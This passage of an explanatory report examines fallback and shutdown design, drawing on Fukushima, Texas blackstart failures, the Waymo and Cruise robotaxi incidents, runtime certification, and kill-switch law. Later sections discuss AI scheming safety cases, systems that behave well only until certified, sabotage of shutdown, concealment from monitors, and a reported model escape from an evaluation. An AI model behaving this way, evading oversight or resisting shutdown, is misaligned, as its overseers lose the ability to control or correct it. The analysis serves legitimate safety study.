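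By then the plant's owner, TEPCO, was assuming a tsunami of about 6 m, but the one that arrived reached 14 to 15 m. A mission from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, concluded that the designers had considered tsunamis but that the plant had too few layers of protection against them. Law in Action's *Unthinkable* describes a generator room that was closer to sea level than those at other Japanese plants. Some of the batteries that should have taken over from the generators flooded too.

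TEPCO had already received higher estimates of the possible tsunami height. According to a press account of the IAEA's later report, republished by ICSF, a group that supports fishing communities, TEPCO took no interim measures in response and the regulator did not require prompt action. The generators, battery rooms and switchgear all lacked protection from flooding. Switchgear connects generators to the equipment they power, so a working generator is useless without it. TEPCO could have sealed these rooms without first settling which estimate was right.

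The one generator that kept running, at Unit 6, was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked. Operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator too, but neither could be used because their switchgear flooded.

The emergency plans had the same weakness as the generators. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* notes that Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear accidents and natural disasters, but none for both at once. Officials then had to evacuate people through an area where the earthquake and tsunami had damaged roads and communications.

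After Fukushima, American regulators had earthquake hazards re-evaluated and also adopted a rule on mitigating events beyond the design basis, according to NRC's *Plant-Specific Safety Enhancements After Fukushima*. The rule, which took effect in September 2019, requires plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power, whatever the cause. This only partly avoids the need to predict the event, because the spare pumps and generators must be stored somewhere that survives it.

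### Frozen restart generators in Texas

Most power stations need electricity to start up, so grid operators depend on *blackstart* units to recover from a complete blackout. These generators can start without the grid and then supply power to start other stations. In February 2021 extreme cold disabled much of the generation in Texas. The federal energy regulator's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (FERC, 2021) reports that the Texas operator cut off customers for nearly three consecutive days to prevent a complete blackout, with cuts peaking at 20,000 megawatts of demand.

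The cold that brought the Texas grid close to needing its blackstart units was also impairing most of them. Texas had 28, all with natural gas as their main fuel. According to the news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, the official inquiry by FERC and NERC (the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid) found that 23 of them had an outage, a reduction in output or a similar problem during the storm. These problems did not necessarily coincide, and the grid never collapsed, so nobody knows how many units would have started.

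The restoration plan assumed that gas would keep flowing during a blackout. FERC and NERC's follow-up study, *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), states in a footnote that the operator's simulations still assumed an uninterrupted gas supply. The operator had used those simulations to conclude that it had enough blackstart units. Yet the study warns that gas may be scarce or completely unavailable in a blackout, because the gas and electricity industries depend heavily on each other. Gas producers need electricity to deliver fuel to power stations.

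A second cause was that owners had rated their generators for colder weather than the equipment could withstand. The official report, quoted in FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*, found that 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures *above* the unit's stated design temperature. This figure covers ordinary generators across the affected region as well as blackstart units. At Fukushima the hazard estimate was too low, whereas here the error was in the fragility, the part of the calculation that engineers are supposed to know better. A higher design hazard would not have corrected this error, because the owners still would have had to find out what the equipment could withstand.

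FERC and NERC recommend more realistic tests of blackstart units. Some units can also burn oil stored on site, which often lasts 72 to 96 hours at full output, and the study calls for tests in which they start on that oil alone. The required tests end once a unit has energised a dead section of the grid. Some companies also use the unit to power a transmission line and start the next station, which has helped them improve their restoration plans. The recommendations are voluntary. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extends the inquiry to the other two main US grids.

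### Too many calls for help in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. A team of remote "fleet response" agents answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

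Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power outage. The cars' requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

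Waymo had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Those successes were little evidence that the checks would work in a large one, because waits keep growing once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 20 agents need 30 seconds for each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

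A fallback system can fail without any component breaking. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from *system failures*, in which parts that work as specified interact in a way nobody anticipated. They say this often happens because designers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A test of one car at one dark junction would pass, since the shared cause is the queue. The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company handles each car separately.

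Waymo is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue. It also moves some decisions from the human check back to the AI, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars decide well without that check.

### The car that moved after it had stopped

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over. It stopped with her underneath, then started again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

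This second movement was the fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic, depending on what had been hit, where on the car and how hard. The assumed event was a collision that the software had identified correctly. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report, traced the actual sequence:

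1. The software lost track of exactly where the pedestrian was, and wrongly concluded that something had hit the car's side.
2. For a side impact, it selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software tried to move farther over.
4. The woman's body made a wheel slip. The software took this as a fault in the car's movement and brought it to a halt, without recognising that anyone was underneath.

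The software needed the location of the struck object. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response, because the software treated any struck object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was again a failure of design rather than of a part. The remote staff did not help either, since the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

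Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million. If that estimate is right, they had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of meeting at least one such event in that distance, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the flaw. Deliberate tests could have revealed it only if someone had thought to include a person under the car. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used words like "unrealistic" about tracking a pedestrian in such a crash, and argues that developers should search for hazards methodically instead of relying on their sense of what is reasonable.

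Cruise recalled the software on all 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car where it was. The company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### When is stopping not safe?

Engineers of driverless cars call the end point of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name overstates the safety of this condition, since the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's car should have stayed still, and it caused harm by moving to the side. In the San Francisco power cut, cars that stayed still in the road caused milder harm, of the kind that pulling over is meant to prevent.

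These dangers call for opposite designs. Koopman suspects that Cruise favoured moving because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. He thinks that after detecting a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and stay still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. That seems right, but in a city-wide emergency the car might wait in a long queue for help. A company could deal with this by answering collision calls first, since collisions, unlike traffic-light outages, seldom affect a whole fleet at once.

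Stopping a machine is safe only if it needs nothing more to stay safe and nobody needs it to move or keep working. The reactors at Fukushima shut down when the earthquake struck, but they did not stay safe without cooling. A car stopped on a railway crossing meets neither condition. Software that stops halfway through a transfer between two bank accounts could leave the money in neither.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, sort fallbacks by where they end:

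- A *fail-safe* design goes straight to a safe state, usually by stopping.
- A *fail-degraded* design continues with reduced performance, for example by slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder.
- A *fail-operational* design keeps full performance because duplicate or different equipment takes over.

Fallback designs that preserve more of the service depend on more things. A fail-degraded truck needs a shoulder to pull onto, and a fail-operational truck needs a second system that the same event will not disable, which is the beta-factor problem again. If the second system is another copy of the same AI model, any input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause an error in the other, so $\beta$ for such errors is close to 1.

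Shinde and colleagues propose to measure the difference between what a fallback should do and what it can do in a given place. They grade fallbacks from T0, a seamless takeover, to T3, no workable fallback. The gap is

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}.$$

Suppose engineers design a truck to pull over reliably, which is grade T1. Where parked vehicles block the shoulder, it may only manage to stop in its lane, which is T2, so the gap is 1. The engineers must then weaken the claim, collect more evidence or keep the truck off such roads. A gap of 2 or more invalidates the claim for those conditions unless they change the design or the conditions. To support a grade, they must report how often the manoeuvre succeeded, with a confidence limit, how long it took and where the vehicle ended up. These grades are a proposal to standards bodies, and their thresholds still need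 calibrating. Unlike Cruise's general rule about pulling over, they tie a fallback claim to a place and a type of fault.

### Services that cannot do without the AI

A company can choose a fail-safe design only while people can manage without the service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts British financial firms' uses of AI into three classes. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model in time, *degradable* if it could fall back on staff or simple rules, and *irreducible* if it has no alternative.

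One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces the fixed rules it uses to monitor payments with a learned model. The bank can return to the rules if it keeps them in working order, but if it scraps them, the model becomes irreducible, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Several of the bank's services may also rely on one outside AI supplier, which may serve other banks too. Even if none of these services is critical on its own, they would all fail together if the supplier did.

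The fallback may also never start. An AI model can become less accurate, for instance because its customers have changed, while still answering on time. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running won't detect this. Shelby proposes also testing the model on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure.

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Many firms name human oversight as their protection against AI failures. Shelby accepts this only if the people are actually there, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to stay capable. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and says the firm should classify the service as irreducible, even if the fallback is documented.

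Suppose a call centre's staff used to answer 1,000 queries an hour, and an AI now answers 900 of them. If the company keeps only enough staff for the other 100, its plan to "revert to human agents" covers a tenth of the demand. Those agents could still serve as a fallback if they took only urgent calls, but the company would have to put that in the plan, and someone would have to decide which calls are urgent.

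Shelby argues from invented examples rather than a survey of failed fallbacks, but the robotaxi cases support the argument. Waymo had people to answer requests from its cars, but too few for that day. Cruise had a written plan for responding to serious accidents, but at least one employee told the company's investigators that the team had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". The obvious objection to keeping staff in reserve is that idle staff are expensive, and firms adopt AI partly to employ fewer people. A firm can reduce the cost by sending a small share of everyday work through the manual route, which keeps people in practice and shows how much work they can handle. A firm that finds even this too expensive has chosen to depend on the AI and should disclose that choice.

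### What designers can do, and what a certificate can check

The cases suggest the following rules. A certificate can check part of each one.

| Design rule | What an assessor can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the backup its own power, fuel and connections | Whether it starts with all the normal supplies cut off | Whether it needs something nobody listed |
| Make backups different and keep them apart | Where they stand, how they work and what they share | Whether a larger event could reach them all |
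| Prove the equipment's limits by testing | Whether the whole chain works at its stated limit, including the last step | What happens beyond that limit |
| Provide enough help for everyone who may need it at once | How long each request waits when the whole fleet asks | How many helpers the same emergency keeps away |
| Choose a response that is tolerable even if the diagnosis is wrong | What the system does after each wrong diagnosis on a list | Which wrong diagnoses are missing from the list |
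| Keep the human fallback staffed and practised | Staffing records and the results of unannounced drills | Whether this will still be true next year |

The rule about help is unusual because an assessor can apply it without knowing the hazard distribution. If each car makes one request at a time, a fleet of 1,000 can never have more than 1,000 requests waiting, however bad the emergency. The company can have fewer than 1,000 agents if it shows that its cars can wait safely.

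Checking for shared causes is harder, because an assessor can examine only the ones somebody has thought of. Designers can help by removing things the backup depends on. A switch that disconnects an AI from its servers on command needs power, a working network and someone to send the command. If the switch instead keeps the AI connected only while it receives a steady signal, a power cut, a broken cable or an absent operator will each disconnect it. The designers no longer have to predict which of these will happen. However, this design causes more needless shutdowns and is suitable only where stopping is safe.

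## How long does a certificate stay valid?

A certificate describes a fallback and its surroundings as they were when assessors examined them. The surroundings keep changing, so a certificate can become wrong while the fallback stays exactly the same. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the claim behind a certificate as a small theorem:

$$A_1, \dots, A_n,\; S \;\vdash\; R.$$

A certificate rests on a theorem that if the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, system $S$ meets requirement $R$. Once an assumption stops being true, the theorem no longer supports the certificate, even if the certificate has not expired. Rushby expected broken assumptions to be the main source of failure in carefully built software. Some assumptions break through "software aging", in which a program stays the same while its environment changes.

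### Changes that leave the fallback untouched

A new AI model is the most obvious change, since it may place new demands on the fallback. New uses for the same model matter just as much. A switch that cuts off an AI within ten seconds is quick enough for one that drafts letters, but may be too slow for one that trades shares. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $1.7 million every ten seconds.

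Equipment also wears out. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* finds that measures of a backup generator's reliability depend on maintenance and can vary by more than a factor of ten. An owner who cuts the maintenance budget may therefore invalidate a certificate without changing the generator's design. A technician can also invalidate one by adding a network connection that the shutdown controller does not cut. New knowledge can raise the estimated risk even when the equipment is no weaker than before, as new earthquake models did for American reactors.

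The AI can also weaken the safeguards around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers describe how staff who rely too heavily on an AI may let safety practices slip, leaving a weakness that a later model exploits.

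The reviewers also ask how long such a safety case holds. DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each critical level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. But the safety case depends on limits to the model's stealth and situational awareness, and developers want to improve some of the underlying abilities because they make products more useful. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, rather than rely only on an expiry date, which would require predicting how fast those abilities will grow.

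### Indicators that trigger a review

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to watch for such changes with *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists frequent software updates and unforeseen changes in the environment among the reasons. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, one specific claim in the safety case is false.

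Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. A lesser claim is that it stays at least one metre away from them, and engineers can count how often it comes closer. If one car does so unusually often, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or its safety case is probably at fault. This count is a *leading* indicator because it can give warning before anyone is hurt, while a count of accidents is a *lagging* indicator.

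A shutdown system could have a leading indicator too. Suppose monthly drills used to take four seconds, and the certificate states that every server loses its connection within ten seconds of a command. The operator could agree to start a review if any drill takes longer than seven seconds, and to stop using the AI if one takes longer than ten. An eight-second drill would still be within the certified limit, but it would show that shutdown has slowed, perhaps because the company has added servers.

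Counting failures works less well for a very reliable system. A draft NRC guide treated three failures in an emergency diesel generator's last 20 starts as a "strong alert". A generator that fails one start in five would set off this alert in about 79 per cent of 20-start runs, and one that fails one start in 20 would do so in about 8 per cent. But if a shutdown system deteriorated from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100, its owner would probably not notice, because the probability of three failures in 20 demands would still be only about one in 1,000.

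Thresholds need a basis. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the regulator sorts the performance of US reactors into four coloured bands:

| Band | Where it begins | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal performance | No additional oversight |
| White | Beyond the worst value that about 95% of plants had recorded | Possibly more oversight |
| Yellow | Core-damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 a year | Specific action by the NRC |
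| Red | Core-damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 a year | The NRC treats the loss of safety margin as unacceptable |

Some indicators have no yellow or red band because staff could not connect them to a level of risk. The white threshold is based on a long record of similar plants, and the yellow and red thresholds are based on risk models. AI services have no comparable record or risk models, so their thresholds would have to come from the certificate's own limits, as in the drill example.

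The NRC compared its indicators with earlier ratings of 17 plants. The indicators separated good plants from poor ones but were less reliable for plants in between, and some poor plants had design problems that no indicator measured. The NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning. Its *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), a draft index for standby safety systems, leaves common-cause failures to inspectors, although these are the most likely to defeat a backup in an extreme event.

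What should an indicator do to the assessors' confidence? Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, these are

$$\frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \frac{s}{r+s+2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Herd and Heinemann give the example of software that detects traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. If it then missed 20 cones in a row, adding them to the count would lower belief only to 0.948, because the old tests outweigh the new evidence. They instead move belief directly to disbelief when an indicator crosses its threshold, and rebuild it gradually while the indicator stays within bounds.

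The quick penalty suits a safety system, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability, so assessors can't use it in the earlier reliability formulas. The demonstration also took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is available, but a car on a real road has no such record of what it missed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that live data can overwhelm the people maintaining a safety case, and that no common standards exist for updating one automatically.

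### A limit on one-time certification

Indicators would be optional if a thorough enough test could settle the matter in advance. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no test can do this for a system that behaves normally until certification and differently afterwards. The expected number of extra harmful events is at least

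$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma).$$

- $H$ is the number of uses that the certificate allows without further monitoring.
- $p$ is the probability of a harmful event in each use of a normal system.
- $v$ is that probability after the behaviour has changed.
- $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable probability that the test rejects a normal system, so a normal system passes with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

Suppose a certificate covers 1,000 uses, $p$ is one in 10,000, $v$ is one in 100 and $\gamma$ is 5 per cent. The expected excess is then at least

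$$1{,}000 \times (0.01 - 0.0001) \times 0.95 \approx 9.4,$$

whereas a normal system would cause 0.1 events on average in the same 1,000 uses.

Before certification, the assessors cannot observe any difference between the two systems, so both pass with the same probability. This requires the system to match a normal one in the whole pattern of its results, not just in the average. After a pass, each of the $H$ uses adds $v-p$ to the expected number of events. The proof also assumes that the certificate is irrevocable and that nobody acts on what happens later.

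A stricter test doesn't help because it only collects more evidence about the period before the change. Singh calculates that showing an event rate to be less than one percentage point above a normal 45 per cent would take about 23,000 trials on average. A system that changes only after certification would behave normally in all of them. The assessors could reject more systems, but even if they rejected half of the normal ones, the expected excess would still be about five events. Delaying the certificate doesn't make the $H$ uses after it any less exposed to a change.

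An expiry date helps only if renewal includes a review of what happened in use. If assessors just repeat the original test, a system that behaves normally in tests but not in use will pass every time. Bootstrapping uses the record of use, but it assumes that the next period will resemble the last.

Singh also measured the effect in 48 matched pairs of simulated runs, all of which had passed certification. The systems that changed afterwards committed 96 violations in 192 tasks, and the unchanged ones committed none in 191. Similarly, some cars had software that kept emissions within limits during tests but not on the road. If a service's customers change the week after certification, the later uses are no longer exchangeable with the tests, and the event rate may rise in the same way even if nobody intended to deceive.

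A simple fallback is less exposed to this problem than the AI it guards, because engineers can inspect all of a short program and rule out behaviour that depends on the date or on having passed a test. The problem matters most when the fallback's certificate relies on the AI behaving well, for example by assuming that the AI seldom approaches its limits. The two-channel bound with $p_A$ set to 1 makes no such assumption, so it still holds if the AI changes, as long as the fallback's specification covers the new demands.

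### Monitoring with the power to revoke

The excess grows in proportion to $H$ because nobody reacts to the events after certification. Singh's remedy is to keep counting them and to withdraw the certificate permanently when there are too many. If $K_t$ harmful events have occurred in the first $t$ uses, the monitor calculates

$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p}\right)^{t-K_t},$$

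where the rates $r_j$ are evenly spaced between $p$ and 1. Each term measures how much better the rate $r_j$ explains the record than the normal rate does. The monitor stops the system when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and the probability of ever stopping a normal system by mistake within the $H$ uses is then at most $\alpha$.

With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent in the example above, the monitor stops the system by its fourth harmful event, however the events are spaced. Without the monitor, the changed system would cause an average of ten. Singh proves that, in general, the excess above the normal rate grows no faster than roughly the square root of $H$.

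In 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It revoked 45 of the 48 certificates and raised no false alarms in 48 deployments of normal systems. A simpler monitor that looked for one particular higher event rate allowed 4.71 violations per deployment. It can miss a system whose event rate is raised but stays well below that rate.

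However, the systems carried out only 12.21 of their 24 tasks on average, and much of the drop in violations came from this loss of work. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations. The remaining reduction, from six to 3.81, came from a lower violation rate in the tasks that did run. The lost work matters if no one else can do it, so revoking an AI's certificate requires a fallback for its tasks.

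Monitoring also has to recognise every harmful event, using records that the system cannot alter. It acts only after harm has begun, so stopping at the fourth event is a good result when the events are wrongly sent emails but a terrible one when they are plane crashes.

### Certifying part of the system at run time

A fallback for extreme events may also go for years without a demand, leaving the monitor nothing to count. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, considered this problem for aircraft software that takes over when pilots are losing control. Such software must work in situations nobody foresaw, without causing new trouble the rest of the time. Some of it adapts during flight, so its final behaviour does not yet exist when certifiers assess it. Rushby proposed moving part of the certification to run time as well.

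In the modest version, engineers take the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ from the safety case and build monitors that check them during operation. If an assumption fails, a higher-level recovery system takes over. In the ambitious version, software builds the controller during operation. It treats the problem as a game against the environment and looks for a strategy that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the environment does. Certifiers would then examine the model of the aircraft and trust the method that turns it into a controller.

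A run-time check is attractive because it has to deal only with the situation at hand, whereas a designer must imagine every situation in advance. No one needs to know how common the situation is. But the approach has several difficulties, most of which Rushby acknowledges.

Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its software assumed there would never be more than one. A monitor for that assumption would have had to recognise a faulty accelerometer, which the unit itself had failed to do.

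Engineers can record how the software behaves in tests and set an alarm for behavior the tests didn't show. This alarm is hard to interpret for a fallback built for extreme events, because a real emergency will often look new and may set off the alarm while the fallback is working correctly. If an untested situation is a more likely explanation than a fault, Rushby suggests logging the anomaly without acting on it. Treating it as a fault could do harm, as when the A300's displays went blank.

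Monitors also cannot enforce a requirement that something good will *eventually* happen, because it might still happen later. Adding a deadline makes the requirement enforceable. For example, Rushby suggests a rule that the fuel pumps must run at least once an hour for the A340 whose engines ran out of fuel while other tanks still held some.

Time is the hardest constraint for the ambitious version, since an aircraft out of control may leave only seconds for a calculation. Rushby proposes starting from a safe default and improving on it for as long as time allows. Choosing a response may also need less precision than making a diagnosis. For a failing jet engine there are only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge the fire extinguisher. The software can stop analysing once it can choose one.

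Even the modest version is of little use if it first detects a broken assumption during an emergency, when there may be nothing left to switch to. The checks should therefore run all the time. A shutdown controller could confirm every minute that it has power, that it can reach every server, and that the list of connections still matches the one its assessors saw. If a check fails, the operator can pause the AI while that is still easy.

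## What do laws and standards require?

An operator who runs such checks every minute does more than most laws require. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires the developer of a large AI model to be able to switch it off, and the European Union's rule on stop buttons does not apply yet. Engineering standards for safety equipment are older and stricter. They express reliability in numbers, but users choose the number to meet and the event to design for.

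On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a law written for exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest AI models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's account of the episode. He objects that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

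The order also required Anthropic to have a means of shutdown, but this was easy to meet because the company only had to close a service it controlled. The order therefore offers little evidence about how to stop an AI that has escaped its operator's control.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

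Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each company to maintain the technical means to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill also lists graduated measures for a credible risk of an incident. A company could slow the model, restrict access to it, give it less computing power, disable one capability, suspend the whole system or shut it down. It could also move whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which is the closest the bill comes to a fallback controller. But the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring these measures, so the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), overstates the text when it describes the ability to throttle a model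 as a requirement.

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
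- loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and could order only proportionate action. The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

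### What the bill leaves out

The audit comes after a shutdown order, by which time a faulty switch would already have failed. The bill does not require drills beforehand or set a maximum shutdown time or probability of failure on demand. The Secretary could put such requirements in the rule, but does not have to. The bill also calls for voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, 90 days after the deadline for the binding rule.

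The bill also does not state what the switch must withstand. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction is one ground for ordering a shutdown, but the company might have to carry out that order with the sabotaged equipment. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A company could have all four capabilities under normal conditions and lose them in that situation.

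Another clause excuses a technical defect that causes a violation, as long as the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a missing form, but it could also excuse a defect in a shutdown switch that the company discovers only when it tries to obey an emergency order.

Finally, incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion lets companies do this without triggering a shutdown order whenever an attack succeeds. It also exempts them from reporting what may be the best early evidence that an AI can defeat its controls.

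The exclusion may cover the event that prompted the bill. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others. The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems behind this incident. They could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

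### The case for and against a mandatory switch

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that a company can stop its own model. In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says Congress should settle this before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes, and expects developers who can stop their systems to release them sooner and in riskier markets. Such releases are good for business, but they could offset some of the safety that the switch adds.

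In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies would meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. He also thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the kill-switch power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to use it wrongly.

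The worry about a false baseline is justified because the bill doesn't require testing. A company with an untested shutdown command might comply as fully as one that has tested its command with the network down. But this is a better reason to add a testing requirement than to have no requirements at all.

The risk that a shutdown power will be misused depends on what triggers it and how its use can be appealed. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize proposals for kill switches for leaving unclear who may use them, what they turn off and when that is justified. The bill names an official and lists four kinds of incident that can trigger an order, but three of them require no minimum harm. For example, the concealment trigger would cover a customer-service AI that hides a minor mistake from its monitor, although any order would still have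 to be proportionate.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. These protections are slow for a service that hospitals or banks may depend on, because a needless shutdown does harm from the first hour. They are still more than Rozenshtein found in the export-control order. The bill would also require a report to Congress each time.

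In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January; otherwise, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in kill switches from both parties but describes the prospects as uncertain under a divided government. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. An accord he signed with AI company leaders in September is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety audits.

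### Stop buttons in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Under the current wording of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The US bill does not mention a safe state. But the EU duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not define the safe state or specify how reliably the system must reach it.

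Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Because the article says that providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, a provider who achieves resilience in another way needs no fallback. The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" also doesn't specify any event for an assessor to test against.

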